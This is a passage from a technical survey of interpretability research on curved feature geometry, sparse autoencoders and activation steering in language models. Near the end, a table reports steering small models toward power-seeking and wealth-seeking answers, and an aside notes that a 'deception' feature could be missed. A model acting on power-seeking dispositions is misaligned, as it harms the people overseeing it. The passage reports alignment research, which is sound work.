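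The third step is the least well understood. Turning a dial by a fixed amount is a linear operation, but here the second number sets the amount, and the formula for the result multiplies the two numbers' coordinates together:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the perceptrons use identities like this one, but they couldn't isolate the computation. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama than of the other two models.

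A model could in principle add by moving along the number line alone. Preliminary results suggest that GPT-J's number line is too noisy for this, and that the model would make considerably more mistakes if it added this way.

### Counting the characters in a line

The best-understood curved representation in a large commercial model helps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decide where to break lines in fixed-width text (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*). If each line can hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word would add 10 with its space and full stop, the model should start a new line. It receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the lengths itself.

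When Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model keeps the count along one direction. The team had started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress with them.

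The mechanism they eventually found has five parts:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break. They allow about four characters per token and correct for unusually long or short ones. Each head in the first layer writes almost along a straight line, and the sum of several heads' outputs makes the curve.
2. On each line-break token, the model stores the length of the line that has just ended, using a similar curve.
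3. "Boundary heads" rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity between matching points is at most about 0.25 before this step and close to 1 after it. When the end of the line is near, a boundary head attends strongly to the previous line break.
4. Several boundary heads respond most strongly at different distances from the end. One of them gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but the heads together can tell these cases apart.
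5. The model stores the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

So a computation that depends on curves ends in a decision that is close to linear.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count's role by ablating its subspace, which seriously impaired prediction only when the correct next token was a line break. Replacing the count with the average activation for a different count also changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions. They then used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the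 line break, whereas most of the 180 character pairs they tried left a line break as the top prediction.

The third step would not work in a single dimension, because an attention head compares two tokens with a dot product, which in one dimension is just the product of two numbers. A count of 45 in a 50-character line gives 2,250, and so does a count of 25 in a 90-character line, although 5 characters remain in the first case and 65 in the second. With curves, a head can rotate the count so that the dot product peaks at a chosen distance from the end of the line. To keep 150 counts distinguishable in one dimension, the model would also need either very large activations for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve can keep all the vectors at a similar length.

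*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up, also found features whose activation rises and then falls as the position in the line increases. It reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks.

### Why models bend their representations

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a mathematical account of these shapes in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates with the number of days between them. Let $\phi(z)$ be the unit vector that represents the value $z$. If $\phi$ is continuous and never gives two values the same vector, the representation has the same basic layout as the concept. An ordered concept such as the year becomes an open curve, and a cyclical one such as the date becomes a closed loop.

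Modell and colleagues propose that the curves twist through extra dimensions because this lets later layers compute more in one step. Suppose $z$ runs from 0 to 1 and the model stores it along a straight line. A weighted sum of the activation can then only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat as $z$ increases. A neuron that responds most strongly to middling values might need $4(z - z^2)$, which is 0 at both ends and 1 at $z = 0.5$. A weighted sum can produce this if another dimension holds $z^2$, in which case the stored values lie on a curve. Further dimensions make more functions available.

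Gurnee and colleagues give a complementary explanation. Ideally, the model's representation of each character count would be similar to those of nearby counts and unrelated to those of distant ones, but that would take far more dimensions than the model uses. They showed mathematically that the best approximation in a few dimensions has ripples, meaning that similarity falls below zero as two counts move apart, then rises again, as it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

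Modell and colleagues also make a prediction about distance. They assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between them. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart, so for small $d$

$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\| = \sqrt{2 - 2g(d^2)} \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; d$$

Each small step along the curve is therefore a fixed multiple of the corresponding step in the concept. Long distances are sums of these steps, so the same ratio holds for them when they are measured along the curve rather than straight across.

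This prediction held well for dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two distances, and less clearly for colours. It failed for years in GPT-2, because recent years were spread further along the curve. When Modell and colleagues instead measured distance with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as the decade from 1900 to 1910. The result is plausible but weaker evidence than a successful prediction, since they chose the new scale after the first one failed.

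The task also affects the shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, fitted competing shapes to activations from several model families and scored how well each one preserved distances. A circle fitted calendar dates best when the prompt asked who had done something first. When it asked who was born in a particular season, separate clusters fitted best, although the scores for different shapes were often close. Adding noise to the fitted subspaces harmed the models' reasoning, while the same amount of noise in random subspaces had almost no effect.

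### Position stored as size

On a circle, the angle identifies the day, and Engels and colleagues found that the distance from the centre reflects how strongly the feature is present. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. They found a code in which a vector's size carries information of its own.

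Suppose the symbols A and C have directions $u_A$ and $u_C$, and each position has a scale: 1 for the first, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third. The network would store the sequence C, A, C as

$$1\,u_C + 0.1\,u_A + 0.01\,u_C = 1.01\,u_C + 0.1\,u_A$$

The largest part is C, so the network outputs C and subtracts $1\,u_C$. This leaves $0.1\,u_A + 0.01\,u_C$, in which A is largest, so the network outputs A and subtracts $0.1\,u_A$, leaving only the final C. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to read the next.

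They tested it by trying to replace one symbol in the network's memory with another. In the table, "separate subspaces" means that each position has its own linear subspace, and "pairs" means that each pair of neighbouring symbols does. The figures are the share of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence.

| Network size | Separate subspaces | Pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
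| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion edit worked, probably because they lacked room for the 270 distinguishable directions that 30 symbols in nine positions would need. The onion needs only 30. In a network of size 64, linear probes and a more flexible neural-network probe designed to read every position at once failed to recover the sequence, but probes that removed the symbols one at a time succeeded.

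The larger networks had linear subspaces for each position, so onion representations may matter only in tiny models. Csordás and colleagues reply that large language models also have to fit very many features into relatively few dimensions. However, they didn't test transformers, and an onion is better suited to tasks that use items in a fixed order than to tasks that might need any item at any time.

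### Is a circle still linear?

A circle lies in a flat, two-dimensional subspace, so defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can still call circular features linear. Engels and colleagues accept in a footnote that the circles are linear in this sense. After the first version of their paper, they changed its title from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

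This defence preserves much of the linear account. An activation can still be a sum of contributions from different features, with the day contributing a vector from its plane instead of a multiple of one direction. A linear readout with two rows can recover both coordinates, so the circle can pass the test that Lee and colleagues propose if the researcher defines the concept as a position on a circle. Ablating the plane should remove the information it holds about the day. Moving every day forward by a fixed number of days is also a linear operation, given by the rotation matrix.

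One direction isn't enough to represent the days of the week. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6 and spaced evenly around a circle, the best linear formula for predicting a day's number from its position has a typical error of 1.2 days. Adding one fixed vector also doesn't move every day forward by the same amount. For example, adding Tuesday to the vector that takes Monday to Friday gives a point outside the circle that is nearest to Thursday, but the right answer is Saturday. (A later section covers methods that steer along the curve instead.) When the size of the shift is also an input, as in "four days after Monday", the model has to combine two representations by something like multiplication, which a linear map can't do.

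The claim that a representation is flat becomes weaker as it allows more dimensions. Any seven points lie in a flat subspace of at most six dimensions, so finding such a subspace for the seven days would reveal nothing about the model. Fitting seven days in two dimensions is informative, as is fitting 150 character counts in six. But Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions and found that the apparent circles also bend up and down. If another dimension can be added whenever a plane doesn't fit, the claim rules out very little.

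Olah counts a curved feature as linear if scaling its vector changes only how strongly the feature is present. The circle of days meets this condition, but onion representations do not, because scaling a symbol's vector by a tenth moves the symbol to a different position in the sequence. All the positions share one subspace, so ablating it to erase the second symbol would also erase the rest of the sequence.

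## Hierarchies of concepts and the limits of sparse autoencoders

### Animals, mammals and right angles

Different days are values of one concept, as are different numbers. Other concepts are nested, so that every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives how the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" should be related if adding each vector changes only the concept it represents.

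Park and colleagues' theory covers the last layer, where adding a vector to the activation changes each word's score by the dot product of that vector with the word's output vector. Under their definition, a vector represents "animal" if adding it makes animal words more likely relative to other words without changing the relative probability of any two animal words. Adding it must therefore raise the scores of "dog" and "eagle" by the same amount.

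Suppose the output vectors are $(2, 1, -4)$ for "dog", $(2, -4, 1)$ for "eagle" and $(0, 0, 0)$ for "oak". The table shows how each addition changes the scores.

| Vector added | Dog | Eagle | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, $(2, 0, 0)$ | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Mammal, $(2, 1, 0)$ | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird, $(2, 0, 1)$ | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Mammal minus animal, $(0, 1, 0)$ | +1 | −4 | 0 |

The vector in the last row favours mammals over other animals. Since that is a distinction among animals, adding the animal vector shouldn't affect it, which requires the two vectors to be at right angles:

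$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

If the animal vector were $(2, 0.5, 0)$ instead, adding it would raise "dog" by 4.5 and "eagle" by only 2, so it would partly be a mammal vector. The mammal and bird vectors are therefore each the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it.

A set of alternatives forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one category at each corner. Mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, and adding reptile makes a tetrahedron. The first three can't lie on one line, because then the model could not make one more likely without changing the relative probabilities of the other two. The triangle is perpendicular to the animal vector.

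Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues first "whiten" the output vectors $\gamma(y)$, which means subtracting their average and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction:

$$g(y) = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\right)$$

This leaves the model's predictions unchanged if the activations are changed to match. But without whitening, parent and child concepts are no longer at right angles.

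"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tested its theory on the open model Gemma-2B, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, the researchers estimated a vector from 70% of its words and measured the other 30% along it. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. Adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal" shifted the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, but shifted the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. The standard deviation of the second shift was 1.22, so individual pairs of words did move.

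### Right angles between nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories with no hierarchy. One category included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", according to an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. These categories also produced right angles and polytopes, and so did animal categories when the researchers replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

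Part of the explanation is that random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's 2,048. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically within about 0.02 of zero. Whitening pushes the word vectors further apart. Polytopes arise even more easily, because a few random points in such a space almost never fall inside the shape formed by the others.

The equation for parents and children needs a further explanation, because a parent and child are not independent vectors. Golechha and colleagues illustrate it with six made-up tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If each category's vector is the average of its members, then

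$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{lant}} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

and the difference is zero, exactly as the theory predicts for real hierarchies. (The original example adds the vectors instead of averaging them, in which case this equation fails.) The result follows from putting the lants inside the bleggs, and the words' meanings play no part in it.

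Golechha and colleagues also found that the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" are perpendicular, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. This objection is weaker because, under Park and colleagues' definition, any word that isn't about joy should have zero component along the joy vector, including words about sadness.

Park and colleagues ran several controls, some more useful than others. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category $r$, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues point out that this was bound to happen, because if the child $c$ is perpendicular to $r$, then $(c - r) \cdot r = -\|r\|^2$, which can't be zero. If $c$ and $r$ have equal length, the cosine between $c - r$ and $r$ is −0.71.

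A better control shuffled the output vectors among the words, which destroys their meaning but keeps the categories nested. The right angles remained, as expected from the blegg example. Park and colleagues then estimated every category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample no longer fell entirely inside its parent's. Cosines moved to around −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero with the real ones. This is probably because shuffled categories have nothing in common except the words they share, whereas real mammal words resemble one another, so the estimate depends little on which of them are sampled.

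Other evidence for hierarchy doesn't depend on right angles. Categories with the same parent, such as mammals and birds, have similar vectors in Gemma, and the similarity vanishes when the vectors are shuffled. Near-perpendicularity in high dimensions can't explain this. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) proposes a simpler cause, which is that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. From this assumption it derives that the directions along which word vectors vary most should separate broad branches, while directions with less variation should separate finer ones. This pattern appears in word2vec, an older method for making word vectors, and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. On this account, the hierarchy is real but doesn't require exact right angles.

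Most of this work concerns single words at the last layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines intermediate layers and names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as an instance of "baseball player".

### How a flat dictionary handles a hierarchy

If "animal", "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors, a method that looks for separate directions may have trouble telling them apart. Park and colleagues raised this concern about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A standard SAE computes the activations of all its dictionary entries in a single step, and nothing in its design marks one entry as the parent of another.

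One consequence is feature splitting, where a small SAE may have a single entry for mathematics but a larger one has separate entries for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one entry for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm, because a researcher can find both entries and combine them.

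Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S". It activated on most such tokens but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. An entry for variants of "short" activated instead. The "starts with S" component of its direction was about a fifth as large as the main entry's, but the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of that component.

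Ablating the "short" entry sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the entry's "starts with S" component. So the model still had and used the first-letter information, but the SAE had moved it to an entry with a different label.

SAE training encourages this because it penalizes activity. Let $s$ and $t$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for everything else about "short". The activation for "short" is $s + t$.

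- With separate entries for $s$ and $t$, both must have an activity of 1, for a total of 2.
- With entries for $s$ and for $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$, only the second is needed, at an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Both dictionaries reconstruct "short" perfectly, and the second also handles "sun" and "sand" with its "starts with S" entry, $s$. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, and $s$ stays off for "short".

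Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. An SAE with four entries recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child. The linear representation hypothesis held exactly for this data, so the failure came from the SAE and not from curvature in the data.

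Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active entries. The count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main entries were completely inactive and one other entry clearly took their place. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

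First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always known. The same problem could affect an entry that appears to track deception. Researchers usually label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most, so they don't see the cases where it should have activated but didn't.

### Extracting one feature at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the way an SAE chooses its entries. They assume a looser version of Park and colleagues' geometry, in which directions at different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles but directions at the same level may overlap. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing:

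1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every dictionary direction and choose the entry with the largest one.
3. Subtract that entry's contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

Suppose the dictionary has $(1, 0, 0)$ for "animal", $(0, 1, 0)$ for what distinguishes mammals and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ for what distinguishes birds. Reading the activation $(2, 1, 0)$ along all three at once gives 2, 1 and 0.6, and the 0.6 is a false positive for "bird". Matching pursuit first chooses "animal" and subtracts it, leaving $(0, 1, 0)$. It then chooses "mammal", which leaves nothing, so "bird" stays at zero. Each step is linear, but its input depends on the earlier choices, much as in decoding the onion representations one symbol at a time.

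Costa and colleagues compared the matching-pursuit SAE with other SAEs on artificial data containing 20 concepts, 11 parents and 9 children. Two ordinary SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE, designed for hierarchies, kept parents and children apart but made siblings look more opposed than they were. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both parent-child and sibling relationships when siblings overlapped only moderately, but it also deteriorated when they overlapped heavily.

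Costa and colleagues ran most of their tests on real models with vision and vision-language models. On four of these, the new SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than the others with the same number of active entries. In CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space, ordinary SAEs tended to learn separate entries for pictures and text, while the matching-pursuit SAE found more that responded to both. The results for language models were preliminary. They don't present the design as a better SAE in general. The algorithm takes the best entry at each step even if a different combination would work better overall, and its assumptions may be a poor fit for data without a hierarchy.

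Reconstruction accuracy matters because SAEs always leave out part of the activation. Engels and colleagues studied this error, which they called dark matter, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Some of it could come from directions missing from the dictionary. If a direction $d$ is missing, the error contains $(d \cdot x)\,d$, a linear function of the activation $x$, and a larger dictionary could fix the problem. But Chanin and colleagues cite Engels's work as showing that not all of the error is linear. Costa and colleagues suggest that the rest includes features that no single linear step can read, and that matching pursuit may recover some of them. Their evidence is indirect, since a better reconstruction doesn't identify what earlier ones missed.

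### Curves in pieces

Curved concepts cause SAEs a related problem. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways in which a dictionary of straight directions can represent a curve:

- In capture, a small fixed group of entries is active everywhere on the curve, and their strengths work like coordinates.
- In shattering, each entry covers its own stretch and is silent elsewhere, so a circle of days might become seven separate day detectors.
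- In dilution, many entries cover overlapping stretches, and no small group of them accounts for the whole curve.

All three can reconstruct the activations well, so a researcher can't tell from a low error which one they are looking at. Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture is possible in principle. If a curve lies in $k$ dimensions and $k$ dictionary entries span exactly those dimensions, an ideal encoder with a low enough error will use those entries, provided that no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine above $1/(2k - 1)$. For the six-dimensional curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, that limit would be 0.09. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds such a dictionary or that a real SAE's one-step encoder would use it.

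On artificial mixtures of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, the SAE captured the shapes best with about four active entries per input. The shapes shattered with fewer active entries and became diluted with more. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and it may differ between concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many entries it took to reconstruct known curves, such as those for temperature, colours and years. Reconstruction kept improving with more entries, well past the number of dimensions each curve occupies, as dilution predicts. On the curve for years, most SAEs learned some entries that followed the last digit, activating once every ten years, and others that followed the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from the company where many of the researchers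 work, gives a simpler case. One entry, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", covers one end of the temperature curve, and an entry about extreme heat covers the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither suggests that the model has a temperature scale.

This may also explain why two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different dictionaries. A curve can be divided into pieces in many ways, and no particular one is correct.

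To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which entries are active at the same time. They set $s_i = 1$ if entry $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often entry $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two entries affect each other's chances of being active once the model has accounted for all the others. Couplings are positive between entries that capture a curve together and strongly negative between entries that shatter it, because a day that is Monday can't also be Thursday. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that two entries belong together.

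Engels and colleagues grouped entries by the similarity of their directions, which was enough to find the circles for days and months. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this method can miss other curves, since entries for distant parts of a curve may point in unrelated directions. In their comparison, the couplings clearly separated the entries for colours, days and temperature, while the similarity of directions did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one entry is active given that another is, did about as well as the couplings. The comparison used only three entries for each concept, so it is weak evidence for preferring one measure over another.

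Without any labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias in one of the Llama SAEs. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. But Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround, because many entries respond to more than one thing, which blurs the couplings, and because the method can only regroup the pieces an SAE has already made. They would prefer a method that looks for curves and surfaces from the start.

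## Why steering along a straight line can miss its target

A researcher can read a curved concept one piece at a time, but changing it is harder, because the usual way to steer a model is to add the same vector to every activation. Braun writes this additive steering as

$$a \mapsto a + \lambda s$$

where $a$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $s$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the strength. To make a model more short-sighted, for example, Braun used multiple-choice questions such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model processed each question twice, once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one, and $s$ is the average difference between the two activations. This recipe is called contrastive activation addition.

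The method assumes that $s$ has the same effect from every starting point and that a larger $\lambda$ gives more of that effect. The second assumption can fail even when a concept has a perfectly straight direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) point out in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that adding a vector changes both an activation's length and its angle to the concept direction. With the activation $(3, 4)$ and direction $r = (1, 0)$ used earlier, adding $2r$ turns the activation 14.5 degrees towards $r$ and lengthens it from 5 to 6.4. Adding $2r$ again turns it only another 8.9 degrees. Aparin and Gaintseva found that seven language models represent concepts mainly through the angle, although the length affects how stable steering is.

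### From Tuesday to Friday

Curvature causes larger errors. If the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, adding the vector from Tuesday to Friday at full strength moves an activation at Tuesday exactly to Friday. At half strength, the activation is only $\cos 77.1^\circ = 0.22$ from the centre, in the same empty region as the midpoint between Monday and Thursday.

If later layers used only the angle, the activation would still pass Wednesday and Thursday in the right order. But one of those two days would be the nearest day for only 29% of the straight path, compared with 67% of the path around the circle. Engels and colleagues found that distance from the centre reflects how strongly the feature is present, so the signal would also be weak on the straight path, which runs closer to the centre. Other information in the activation could have more influence on the answer as a result.

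The Tuesday-to-Friday vector also gives wrong answers from other starting points, as the Monday-to-Friday vector did when added to Tuesday. Adding it twice to Tuesday should move the activation six days forward, to Monday, but the result is 2.9 from the centre and still nearest to Friday.

### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions with ordered answers, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They fitted each curve in three steps:

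1. Reduce the activations at layer 28 to the 64 dimensions along which they vary most.
2. Average the activations for all prompts with the same answer, which gives one point for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on.
3. Draw a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the points in order, joining the ends for days and months.

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the average activations for the starting and final values, $u_0$ and $u_1$ their positions along the curve, and $c$ the function that turns a position into an activation. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the two paths are

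$$\text{straight: } (1-t)h_0 + t h_1 \qquad\qquad \text{curved: } c\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big)$$

Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points on each path, replaced the model's activation with each point in turn, and recorded the probability of every possible answer, averaged over 16 prompts.

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. On straight paths it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight paths, the combined probability of tokens unrelated to the concept was sometimes higher than that of any single value.

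To quantify this, they fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured the distance from each steered output $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on that curve as $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The middle columns of the table show the total of these distances along each path.

| Task | Distance from ordinary outputs, straight | Distance from ordinary outputs, curved | Fit to curve, straight path ($R^2$) | Fit to curve, optimised path ($R^2$) |
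|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The distances are on average 2.8 times smaller for curved steering, but the comparison favours the curve in two ways. The curve is built to pass through the average activation for Wednesday, so it is unsurprising that the model then answers "Wednesday". The straight method also replaced the entire activation, including everything specific to the prompt, while the curved method replaced only the 64 fitted dimensions. Changing the same 64 dimensions with both methods would have been fairer.

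The last two columns come from an experiment that avoids the first problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a sequence of ordinary outputs and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The search began on the straight line and ended much closer to the fitted curve, although the match was loose in the case of ages.

They also tried a two-dimensional concept that the model had to learn from its prompt. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model the words from a long random walk between neighbouring squares. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Steering along one of the surface's coordinates changed the model's vertical position in the grid and left its horizontal position almost unchanged, whereas steering along a straight line again made the position jump.

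### Moving a mean without widening the spread

Steering along a straight line can also reach the intended value but change something else on the way. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

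They then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 by adding half of the vector from the average activation for 300 to the average activation for 700. The mean of the output reached 500, but the variance became much larger than it should have been. Steering along a spline through the averages also moved the mean, but kept the standard deviation close to 100. Someone who checked only the mean would have missed this difference. For instance, an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224.

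A working model can also produce a wide output. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the incoming numbers from 300 to 700, the model's own predictions widened, reflecting uncertainty about the data, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Straight steering had therefore changed the model's uncertainty, when the aim was to change only the mean.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ make separate contributions to the activation:

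$$c(\mu, \sigma) \approx c(500, 100) + u(\mu) + v(\sigma)$$

They measured $u$ by varying only the mean and $v$ by varying only the standard deviation. When both the mean and the standard deviation differed from the starting point, adding $u$ and $v$ failed to predict the activations. This is a more serious problem for the linear account than a curve, because Olah said that a failure of features to add would send researchers back to the drawing board. A path fitted at one standard deviation may not work at another. The evidence is limited to lists of numbers, though similar curves appeared in several other models.

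### Behaviours with two sides

Days and means have many values in a known order, but safety researchers more often have two sets of examples, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) designed a curved steering method for that case.

A distortion ratio measures curvature by dividing the distance between two activations along the fitted surface by the straight-line distance. On the circle of days, the ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for Tuesday and Friday. Raval and colleagues began by computing this ratio and found many values well above 1, which varied between behaviours. However, they measured the straight-line distance in an autoencoder's compressed space and the surface distance by how far the decoded activations moved. Unless the two distances are on the same scale, an autoencoder that only stretches a flat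 space would also give ratios above 1, so the result is weaker evidence of curvature than it looks.

Curveball steering uses polynomial kernel PCA, which describes each activation by its coordinates and their products. For an activation $(x_1, x_2)$, a second-degree version includes $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. The method takes a straight step in this larger space, in the direction from one class's average to the other's, and then finds an activation that approximately corresponds to the result. This step is curved in the original space, and its direction and length there depend on the starting point. The method also keeps the part of the original activation that the kernel description leaves out.

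Raval and colleagues compared this with ordinary additive steering on two small models. The first four rows of the table give the increase in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. The remaining rows give the increase in a score out of 100 from a language model acting as judge. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
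|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigible | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Excited | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humorous | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rude | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sad | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

*Curveball Steering* overstates its results by calling them a consistent improvement. The curved method did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. Linear steering made Llama far ruder and funnier than the curved method did. The curved method's largest gain, for corrigibility in Phi, may have arisen because the linear steps were too short. Linear steering had almost no effect on any of Phi's four multiple-choice behaviours, and the two methods' steering strengths aren't in the same units.

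Raval and colleagues got a clearer result with artificial data, placing two classes on spheres of different sizes in 512 dimensions. On large, nearly flat spheres, the two methods performed about equally. On small ones, linear steering pushed points far off the surface, and longer steps pushed them farther.

### What a curved method needs to know

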